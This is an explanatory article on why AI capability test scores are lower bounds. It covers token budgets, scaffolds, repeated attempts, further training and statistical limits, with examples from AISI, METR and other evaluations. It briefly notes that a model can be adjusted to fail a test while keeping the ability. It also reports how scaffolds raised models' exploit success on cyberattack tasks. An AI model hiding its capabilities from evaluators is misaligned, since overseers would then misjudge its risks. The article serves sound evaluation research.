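# Presenting AI capability test scores as lower bounds to non-technical audiences

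## What a capability score shows and what it leaves open

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, usually by measuring the share of a set of tasks that it solves. Developers run such tests before they release a model, government institutes run their own, and the scores reach officials who have never run one. Evaluators often describe a score as a lower bound, meaning that the model's true ability is at least that high and may be higher. They do so because a test records what a model did under one set of conditions, and the same model often scores higher later when given better instructions, better tools or more computing time.

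Suppose an official who works on chemical security reads that the best AI models correctly answer about 67% of the questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test). FedScoop reported this figure in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The company Scale AI developed the 600-question benchmark with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models (the most capable available), which generally answered about half the questions correctly.

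The official can conclude that the top models, run the way Scale ran them, answered about 400 of the 600 questions correctly, but not that they are incapable of answering the other 200. The score also doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot could make something dangerous. That depends on how much the model adds to what the person could do without it, which researchers measure with human participants. Nor should she treat the score as a safety verdict. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was starting its tests, techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute meant them as early warning signs of harm, not as a way to label systems "safe" or "unsafe".

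### The conditions of a test

A written accounting exam can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The capability evaluation is like the exam paper, and the test protocol is like the rules on the front page, which say how long candidates have, whether they may use a calculator or resit, and how the examiners mark. For an AI model, the protocol covers the software and tools around the model, the computing allowance, the number of attempts, any feedback along the way and the scoring rule.

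Some of these conditions have no equivalent in a human exam. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, asks evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to record which company hosted the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts. Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, since a refusal can receive the same mark as a wrong answer.

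The number of attempts matters more than a lay reader would guess. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes AISI's tests of models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. An evaluator could accurately report this as a 60% success rate or, under a protocol that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, as a solved task.

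Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. The International Network defines it as unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after training. In the exam, a tutor might unlock what a candidate already knows by telling her to read each question twice, show her working and leave time to check, or enhance her abilities with a month of extra lessons. Elicitation of AI models covers both, since it can include further training, so "what the model can do" means what it can do after a reasonable amount of extra work, and people can disagree about what is reasonable. Evaluators also don't always aim for the maximum. Someone who wants to know how a customer-service assistant performs on an ordinary day will elicit only to that level, and the score will probably be a loose lower bound on the model's best performance.

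A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. On its own, a language model only produces text. The scaffold passes that text on, for instance as a command to a computer, and returns the result so that the model can take the next step. A model with a scaffold is like an accountant working at her desk with a calculator, a filing cabinet and a checklist, rather than answering questions in a corridor.

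The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The budget works like a fixed ration of paper in an exam, where a candidate who runs out halfway through a long problem fails it even if she knew how to solve it. The Decoder's article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* summarised AISI's measurements of how token needs grow with task length. An AI agent (a model working through a scaffold) needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for a one-hour task, and billions for a one-week task. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones an official most wants to know about.

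Finally, the elicitation gap is the difference between the score a test recorded and the score the same model could reach with more or better elicitation. If a candidate takes an exam without help, then takes an equivalent one with a tutor's advice, a calculator and enough scratch paper, the gap is the difference between her two marks. But an evaluator usually has only the first mark. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, traces the idea to work by AISI and two independent research organisations that test models, METR and Apollo Research.

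### Why a success counts for more than a failure

"The Last Ones" takes a human expert about 20 hours. One success shows that a model can complete it under those conditions, even if other attempts failed. The failures are evidence of how reliable the model is.

By contrast, failing a task doesn't prove that a model can't do it. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested could solve the same task with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had capped each attempt at 10 million would have correctly recorded a zero for every model, but those scores would have badly understated what the models could do.

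A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability, and a tight budget is only one of them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) mentions others: the model refuses on policy grounds, a website blocks it with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out), or the computing infrastructure breaks down. A person watching a few runs can clear such obstacles, but this is impractical across hundreds of tasks, so some of these failures are likely to count against the model in large automated tests.

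Failures are still some evidence of a model's limits. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) distinguishes one wrong answer on a formal mathematics problem, which does not establish a weakness in mathematical reasoning, from repeated failures on problems that make the same demands, which do point to one. If a model fails forty similar tasks with a generous token budget and a good scaffold, an official has decent grounds for thinking it weak at that kind of task, but not proof, because another team might succeed with a method the evaluators did not try.

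A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Write c(P) for the share of tasks that a model solves, on average, under protocol P. Write C for the highest value that c(P) takes across all the protocols that somebody could plausibly use. The protocol that the evaluators ran, P₀, is one of these, so

C ≥ c(P₀),

and the elicitation gap, C − c(P₀), cannot be negative. Running one protocol gives no comparable inequality in the other direction. To show that C lies below some ceiling, the evaluators would have to try every plausible protocol, or argue convincingly that the untried ones would do no better. That is why a score is informative from below and weak from above. (The inequality also assumes that the successes were genuine. A model that found the answers online can score too high, and then even the lower bound fails.)

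C depends on who "somebody" is. A hobbyist with a laptop can use fewer protocols than a state agency, so a model has a different C for each. The claim that a score is a lower bound is incomplete without the quantity that the score bounds.

With more work, a developer may be able to set an upper bound on what a small and known group of users could get a model to do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes developers replacing the people and models they do not trust with stand-ins chosen to be at least as dangerous. This gets much harder when the setting keeps changing. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, Redwood thinks the developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly argues that an outsider with a better scaffold, more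 computing power or different hunches about a model's strengths can exceed the result obtained by the company that provides the model.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) explains that developers shape a model through training rather than building in specific capabilities one by one. They find out what it can do by testing it, "and sometimes not even then". They cannot yet calculate a model's maximum score the way an engineer can calculate a bridge's maximum load from its design.

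### A lower bound, a margin of error and a forecast

Readers easily confuse a lower bound on capability with two other statements that also put a number below or beyond the reported score.

One is the lower end of a statistical confidence interval. If 67% of 600 questions are answered correctly, the standard formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 71%. (This treats the questions as independent draws from a larger pool.) The interval estimates only how far the score might have moved by chance if Scale had drawn a different 600 questions of the same sort and run the models in the same way. Four times as many questions would halve the interval's width but would not reduce the elicitation gap. A rerun with better tools might produce 80%, far outside the interval, without contradicting it, because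 the interval applies only to the original test protocol.

Statisticians are refining such intervals. The NIST report AI 800-3 separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and applies its methods to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Better statistics make the margin of error for a completed test more accurate, but they can't supply data from tests nobody has run.

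"At least 67%" is slightly too strong for DualChem, because luck alone could have raised the score by a few points. "At least 63%" or "about two-thirds, and possibly more with better tools" would be safer.

A lower bound describes one existing model, so it holds whatever happens to AI development afterward. A forecast is about models that do not exist yet, so it depends on the rate of progress, and estimates of that rate have changed quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was a doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security reported that two newer models then significantly outperformed even the faster trend, and that AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or a new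 pace. AISI added that the evidence does not show how the rate of progress will change or when AI will reach particular thresholds.

### From METR's guidelines to the current guidance

METR's 2024 *autonomy evals guide* explains how to estimate a model's capability meaningfully despite possible elicitation gaps. Its guidelines aim to estimate the capabilities that people could probably reach "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", rather than only those the model already shows. METR gave three reasons for this. People may modify a model after it is released or stolen. Many members of the public will try approaches that no evaluator thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model so that it fails a particular test but keeps the underlying ability.

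Evaluators start with basic elicitation on practice tasks, then sort the remaining failures. Some are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the model refuses, or it submits an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. Evaluators should fix these and rerun the task, or count it as a success. Other failures look like real limits, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to reduce these on the practice tasks but not correct them in the final test. Trade-offs fall between the two groups, because a fix for one task causes trouble on another. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR deliberately kept this claim modest, noting that another team with a hundred strategies might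 still find a large gain within a week. It also described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation.

In 2025, AISI followed with a checklist for its own researchers. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques: prompts that encourage a model to plan or to break a task into parts; tools such as a command line or the internet; generating several answers, from which the evaluator picks the best; a scaffold; and groups of model copies that criticise one another's work. AISI also asks for a proper baseline, a pilot study and a record of negative results. It calls elicitation part science and part craft, and acknowledges that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It uses the experiments to represent malicious actors with varying technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It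 hopes the experiments may also hint at what later models will be able to do, which helps explain why people confuse lower bounds with forecasts.

This advice is for specialists, but the people who act on scores mostly are not specialists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts business decision-makers and procurement staff among the users of evaluation reports. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that providers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the elicitation conditions. That recommendation is sound but doesn't cover how to word the result for such readers. The phrase "it may be higher" doesn't indicate how much higher. An official could take it as a routine technical caveat or as a warning that the model is dangerous, and the evaluator may have meant neither. The first practical question is therefore how to tell officials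 that a score is a lower bound without alarming them needlessly.

The other question is whether calling a score a lower bound shifts the burden of proof. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* calls the elicitation gap the best argument for restricting access to a model, since a provider that cannot put an upper limit on what others will get the model to do has reason to be cautious. A developer could reply that a capability nobody has demonstrated does not justify restrictions.

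## Measuring how far a score can rise

Telling an official that a model could score higher is more useful when someone has checked how much higher. Evaluators can check this with a sensitivity test, in which they rerun an evaluation with more elicitation and see how much the score changes. If using ten times as many tokens raises a model's score from 40% to 41%, the first score was a fair guide to what bigger budgets would achieve. If the score rises to 60%, anyone who relied on the first score badly underestimated the model.

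The test gives the highest score that one team reached with the methods it tried. C, the highest score that somebody could plausibly reach, may be higher, so the measured gap is only a lower bound on the full elicitation gap.

### Running the test

The evaluator keeps the model and the tasks fixed and records a baseline score. She then changes one factor at a time: the token budget, the number of attempts, the feedback after each attempt, the scaffold, or the amount of further training. If she changed the scaffold and the budget together and the score rose by 15 percentage points, she wouldn't know which change caused the rise. She also couldn't tell an official whether a hobbyist with little money could repeat the result. But the factors interact (leftover tokens are of little use if the model may answer only once), so she should finish with a run that combines every change that raised the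 score.

AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments also warns against data leakage, where material from the test gets into the preparation. An evaluator who improves a scaffold by studying the test tasks has partly built the answers into it, so some of the improvement in score won't carry over to new tasks.

The token budget is the easiest factor to study, because one long run also shows what would have happened at every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write sᵢ for the final score of run i and κᵢ for the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run's score at a smaller budget t is then

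Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the score for the whole evaluation at budget t is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes three runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. One succeeds after 2 million, one after 6 million, and one fails. The score is 0% at 1 million tokens, 33% at 2 million and 67% from 6 million onward.

This shortcut assumes that a model behaves the same way whatever its token budget. METR could use it in a 2024 experiment because it hadn't told its agents how many tokens they had. METR pointed out in 2026 that an agent that knows it is running out of tokens may rush to submit its answers. A model actually capped at 1 million tokens might therefore guess, sometimes correctly, when the same model with 10 million would still be working. In that case the curve understates the score at 1 million and overstates the gap.

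Evaluators usually plot these curves with the budget on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same width. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. That pattern appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale, and each further gain of the same size takes twice as much additional budget as the one before.

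At a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, a suite of 70 tasks with five runs each would cost about $3,500 per model, and an evaluator who also varies the scaffold and the feedback would pay several times that.

### What longer runs add

McFadyen and her colleagues, who mostly work at AISI, ran the broadest of these tests. They tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. The main experiment used six models, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the team reused results that AISI had collected under a very similar protocol.

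Each model made five independent runs at each task under each condition. The main experiment had two conditions, one without feedback and one in which the software indicated whether each answer was correct. Both used the same simple scaffold, which let the model submit up to 999 answers. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary.

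To work out how much the large budgets added to scores, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know the usual budget. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 gave no token budget and 28 didn't specify how many answers a model could submit. For the two software benchmarks, they estimated the usual budget by converting published limits on time or turns into tokens.

The table gives the average gain from the usual budget (or the top of the usual range) to the largest budget tested. The figure after ± is the spread. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget. HealthBench uses its own point scale.

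| Benchmark | Tasks used | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert-level academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 advanced mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
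| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering problems | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 difficult medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are almost as large as the averages, so some models gained very little and others far more than 12 points. The FrontierMath figure is also based on only 12 problems.

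The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench came from a token budget only 1.4 times the usual one, so it doesn't show that extra tokens hardly matter on that benchmark. Per tenfold increase in budget, the models improved faster on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, scores barely changed even though the budget grew by a factor of more than 600.

AISI and Irregular found that larger token budgets had large effects in cybersecurity. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until recently, extra budget had rarely changed such results, because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, according to AISI, frontier models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. AISI cautions that this may not hold outside cybersecurity,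 and that METR's results suggest it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed token budget can understate models' abilities by more as models advance. Their data support this on about half of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the newer model gained more per tenfold increase in budget in 12 of the 15 pairs of models, and on the cybersecurity tasks the gains followed release order almost perfectly. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, gains from extra tokens had little relation to release date. Newer models still reached higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently rather than by using fewer tokens.

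### Whether the curve is still rising

A curve that is still climbing when the budget runs out shows that the evaluator stopped too early to see the limit of the method. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the cap as

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

Suppose a model scores 57% with 5 million tokens and 60% with the full 10 million. Doubling the budget added 3 points. Dividing 3 by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, gives a slope of about 10 points per tenfold increase in budget (a tenfold increase is a little more than three doublings). The paper treats a curve with a slope below 1 as nearly levelled off, so this one is still rising steeply.

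The calculation needs only two scores, so an official can do it herself if the evaluator reports results at both half and full budget. It doesn't predict how the model would score with a larger budget. With 100 million tokens, the model might reach 70% or stop at 61%, and finding out would require a longer run.

A curve needs to gain only 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget to reach the cut-off of 1. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs at each, the curve counts as rising if just two of the 500 runs first succeed in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, a single late success gives a slope of 5.5. The label "still rising" is therefore a reason to extend the budget, but only weak evidence that the score would rise much further. McFadyen and colleagues call the cut-off a convention and note that two of the SWE-Bench Pro curves that count as rising look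 as if they would soon flatten.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the 71 short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving at the cap. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and every model had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens.

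A curve can flatten for different reasons. On "The Last Ones", Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because the later steps seemed beyond it, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of them. The test protocol can also flatten a curve. In the main experiment, the software stopped a run when a model submitted three answers in a row that meant the same thing. On SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 92% to 100% of the unsuccessful runs ended this way rather than by running out of tokens, so raising the cap from 16 million to 30 million tokens could not help them. The 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro therefore shows that a higher cap was almost useless with this software, but we don't know what the models would have done if something had pushed them to try a new approach.

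Evaluators who can't afford to test ever larger budgets until scores stop rising need another way to choose a budget. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Very small budgets produce few successes, so each one is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the budget where it is lowest, which is sensible for an evaluator with limited funds. But the model may still score higher with a larger budget, and a government that wanted to break into one particular network might be willing to pay ten times the lowest cost per success.

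### More attempts and better feedback

Scores that barely rise with extra tokens can rise substantially with extra attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's first answer with its best result by the end of the run. Scores rose most on Humanity's Last Exam, by 17.3 points, and least on FrontierMath, by 6.4. The gain was about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and about 10 on TerminalBench. For this comparison, the team counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above the median. An evaluator who varied only the token budget on HealthBench would report almost no gain and miss the 14 or so points available from extra attempts.

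Splitting the same number of tokens across several fresh starts can also raise scores. When the team divided a fixed token budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. FrontierMath rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, because its problems need long stretches of work and each short run had too few tokens to get far. Newer models gained less from fresh starts on all five benchmarks, and some of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator who has always used many short attempts to elicit capabilities may therefore see the gains shrink with newer models and wrongly conclude that elicitation matters less than it used to.

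These gains depend on somebody recognising the right answer. The curves are based on the best answer a model submitted at any point, even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. When the team counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and they fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it. A person who asks a medical question and gets five different replies may have no way to tell which is best. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the right answer, which would make the higher scores more realistic.

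On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it did not. Few people who need an answer to an expert-level question can tell whether a reply is right, but someone who asks a model for a working attack on a computer can test it by running it. The score with feedback is therefore a reasonable lower bound on what a hacker could get from a model, but a poor one for a patient or a student. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro (a gain of 16.0 points with it and 12.7 without), and on the other three benchmarks it had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

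### Better scaffolds

The best-known demonstration that a scaffold can greatly raise a score is from 2024, when models were much weaker. That April, Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of security tests for language models. In one part, models had to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

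Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard because the model received an entire program and had to answer straight away, with no room for reasoning. They built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model browse the code, run its own scripts, watch the program in a debugger and check whether its attack worked. With up to 16 steps in a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's average rose to 0.71, and with ten attempts it reached 1.00.

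They also varied the factors separately. Twenty attempts with the original prompt brought GPT-4 Turbo only to 0.20, all of it partial credit, so most of the improvement came from the scaffold. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.04 with a single Naptime attempt, against 0.02 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to handle so many tools. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 after they added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it.

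Even after this rise, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they could make a difference to security researchers' daily work. The test uses a small program with a known bug, but much of the real work is finding where to look. A large elicitation gap on a benchmark can accompany a small change in what a model can do in practice.

In a similar example from the following year, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a deliberately simple scaffold and got a score of about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems. The best public scaffold for the same model reached 62.2%. Many teams had competed on the leaderboard, and the best scaffolds often used extra computing or prompts written for this particular benchmark. The 29-point difference therefore shows how far motivated developers could raise one model's score,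 but it reveals little about which of their methods worked.

Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, testing five recent models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. One scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it began. Starace published his predictions before collecting the data.

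Changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder questions by 28 points, from 56% with the simple loop to 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results on the harder questions contradicted him. Elaborate scaffolds could also lower scores. On the easier questions, the plan-first scaffold cut the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the study, to 23%, well below its best result. If a score falls when an evaluator switches to a more complicated scaffold, the drop is due to the scaffold, and the evaluator should keep the higher score.

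The 28-point difference probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's structure. A software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs with the two structured scaffolds, and the figure leaves those runs out. Counting them as failures reduces the difference for Opus to 14 points. Leaving them out could inflate the structured scaffolds' scores if the fault affected harder questions more often. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search function. The two structured scaffolds shared the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the data don't separate the effect of the structure from that of the tools. Extra computing doesn't explain the higher accuracy, because the simple loop produced the most text and made the most tool calls, averaged over the five models on the harder questions.

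METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes skilled humans. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and a more elaborate one called Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out. In February 2026, it tested the common suspicion that models would do much better with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

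METR found no statistically significant difference between the scaffolds in either comparison. It tested this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and counting how often each scaffold comes out ahead. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run short of tokens by raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

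People normally use both products interactively, and some of the failures reflected this. GPT-5 with Codex would end a run by offering to do more work, although no user was there to reply. METR thinks better prompts would help moderately and a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might score higher.

METR's null result and Starace's 28 points are compatible. Starace used the simple loop unmodified, while METR had already found which of its scaffolds suited each model and fixed obvious faults before comparing. A team that starts from a well-chosen scaffold has less to gain, so a finding that better scaffolds added almost nothing is hard to interpret without knowing how good the first one was.

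### Further training

Further training, unlike a new prompt or scaffold, changes the model itself, and anyone with a copy of the model can attempt it. In its 2024 experiment, METR gave the same simple scaffold to successive versions of GPT-4, all built on the same underlying model, and ran them on 195 moderately easy tasks, mostly in computing and question answering. The raw version, trained only to predict text, scored 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after training it to follow instructions and use tools, scored 30%. Using unrounded scores, METR put the difference at 26 points, about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

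METR then tried to raise the score by adding tools for browsing and editing files, improving the prompts, and having the model propose eight actions at each step. A separate model, which METR had trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The score rose from 30% to 38%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable.

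The experiment is better evidence for the large effect than for the small one. The 26 points may be somewhat too high, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, but better prompts are unlikely to remove most of the gap. The 8 points are weak evidence of what outsiders could achieve. METR could train the models only through OpenAI's restricted service, and it didn't try the obvious step of training GPT-4 itself on examples of people completing such tasks. It also chose general tasks, for which OpenAI had probably already trained the model. A developer has less reason to train a model in dangerous skills, so an outsider who did so might achieve a larger gain. METR expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

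If a developer tests a model before its training is complete, the score may miss a gain as large as the step from one generation to the next. Testing the finished model captures that gain, leaving out only what a thief or a hobbyist could add by training it further.

### Why no standard correction works

Evaluators can't correct every score by adding the same allowance, because the size of the possible gain varies too much from case to case. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. That is about 40 times the gain from a larger token budget on HealthBench, but less than a fifth of GPT-4 Turbo's rise on the buffer overflow test.

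A separate allowance for each model would work no better. With the faulty runs left out, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points on Starace's harder questions but by only 3 on the easier ones. The allowance would also have to depend on how hard the evaluators had already tried, because a team that has found a good scaffold has already achieved part of the possible gain. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models by the same amount as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. This shows the scale of the problem but can't be converted into points on a particular test.

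An evaluator who wants to say how far a score could rise has to measure it on the same tasks with the same model. If she hasn't, the accurate statement is that nobody has measured the gap between the reported score and what the model could reach. Borrowing a figure from another benchmark would make her report look more precise than it is.

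## Checking that the score is a lower bound at all

Weak elicitation makes a score too low, but luck, generous scoring, prior exposure to the answers, or cheating can make it too high. If these effects outweigh the weak elicitation, the model's true ability is below the reported score, so the score is not a lower bound.

### Luck in a small number of attempts

In April 2026, AISI published results for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", its simulated network attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

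It is tempting to write that the model succeeds "at least 30%" of the time. But a model with a true success rate of only 15% would get three or more successes in about 18% of such ten-attempt tests. To find a limit that luck can't easily explain, an evaluator looks for the success rate p at which three or more successes would happen only 5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05.

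The three subtracted terms are the chances of exactly zero, one and two successes. The solution is p ≈ 0.087, and any lower rate would make AISI's result less likely. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 9%. More attempts would bring the limit closer to the observed rate. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the limit would be about 22%.

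The 6 successes in 10 attempts mentioned earlier came from a newer version of the model, which AISI tested later. The same calculation gives that version a lower limit of about 30%, so "at least 30%" fairly describes it but not the older version, which succeeded 30% of the time.

If a model fails all ten attempts, the calculation gives an upper limit on its success rate instead. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.26, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still plausibly score zero. That limit holds only for the same version of the model under the same protocol. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on a network with industrial control systems, but the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that the earlier version's failure didn't necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because it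 got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network.

Luck also inflates scores when an evaluator tries several setups and reports the best one. Suppose she tests five scaffolds with ten attempts each, and the true success rate is 30% with all of them. There is about a 21% chance that at least one scaffold will succeed on 6 or more of its attempts. If she calculates a 95% lower limit from the best result alone, the limit will be above the true rate about one time in five, rather than at most one time in twenty. She can avoid this by running the winning scaffold again and counting only the new attempts.

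### Generous scoring

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the evaluator counts the task as solved when any of k independent attempts succeeds, the chance of credit is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 65%, but someone who uses the first answer will still succeed only 10% of the time. The gains McFadyen and colleagues found from repeated answers are of this kind.

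Feedback can raise a score even when the model has none of the ability being tested. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. If the software marks wrong answers and allows a second guess from the remaining options, the model will get credit 50% of the time, and with four guesses it will always get credit.

The formula works for repeated attempts at one task, but not for an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was about 50%. Putting 50% and ten attempts into the formula would give a success rate of 99.9%, but about a third of the tasks would probably remain unsolved.

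You can find out whether a score is a lower bound by asking for the model's score on its first answer, without feedback. If the evaluator reports only the best of many answers, the result is a lower bound for users who can retry and check the answers, and the evaluator should say so.

### Answers seen before and faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified, the set of software engineering problems mentioned earlier, turned out to have errors in both directions. It contains 500 problems drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug description and the code, and its fix must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that led the company to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

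OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned.
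- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

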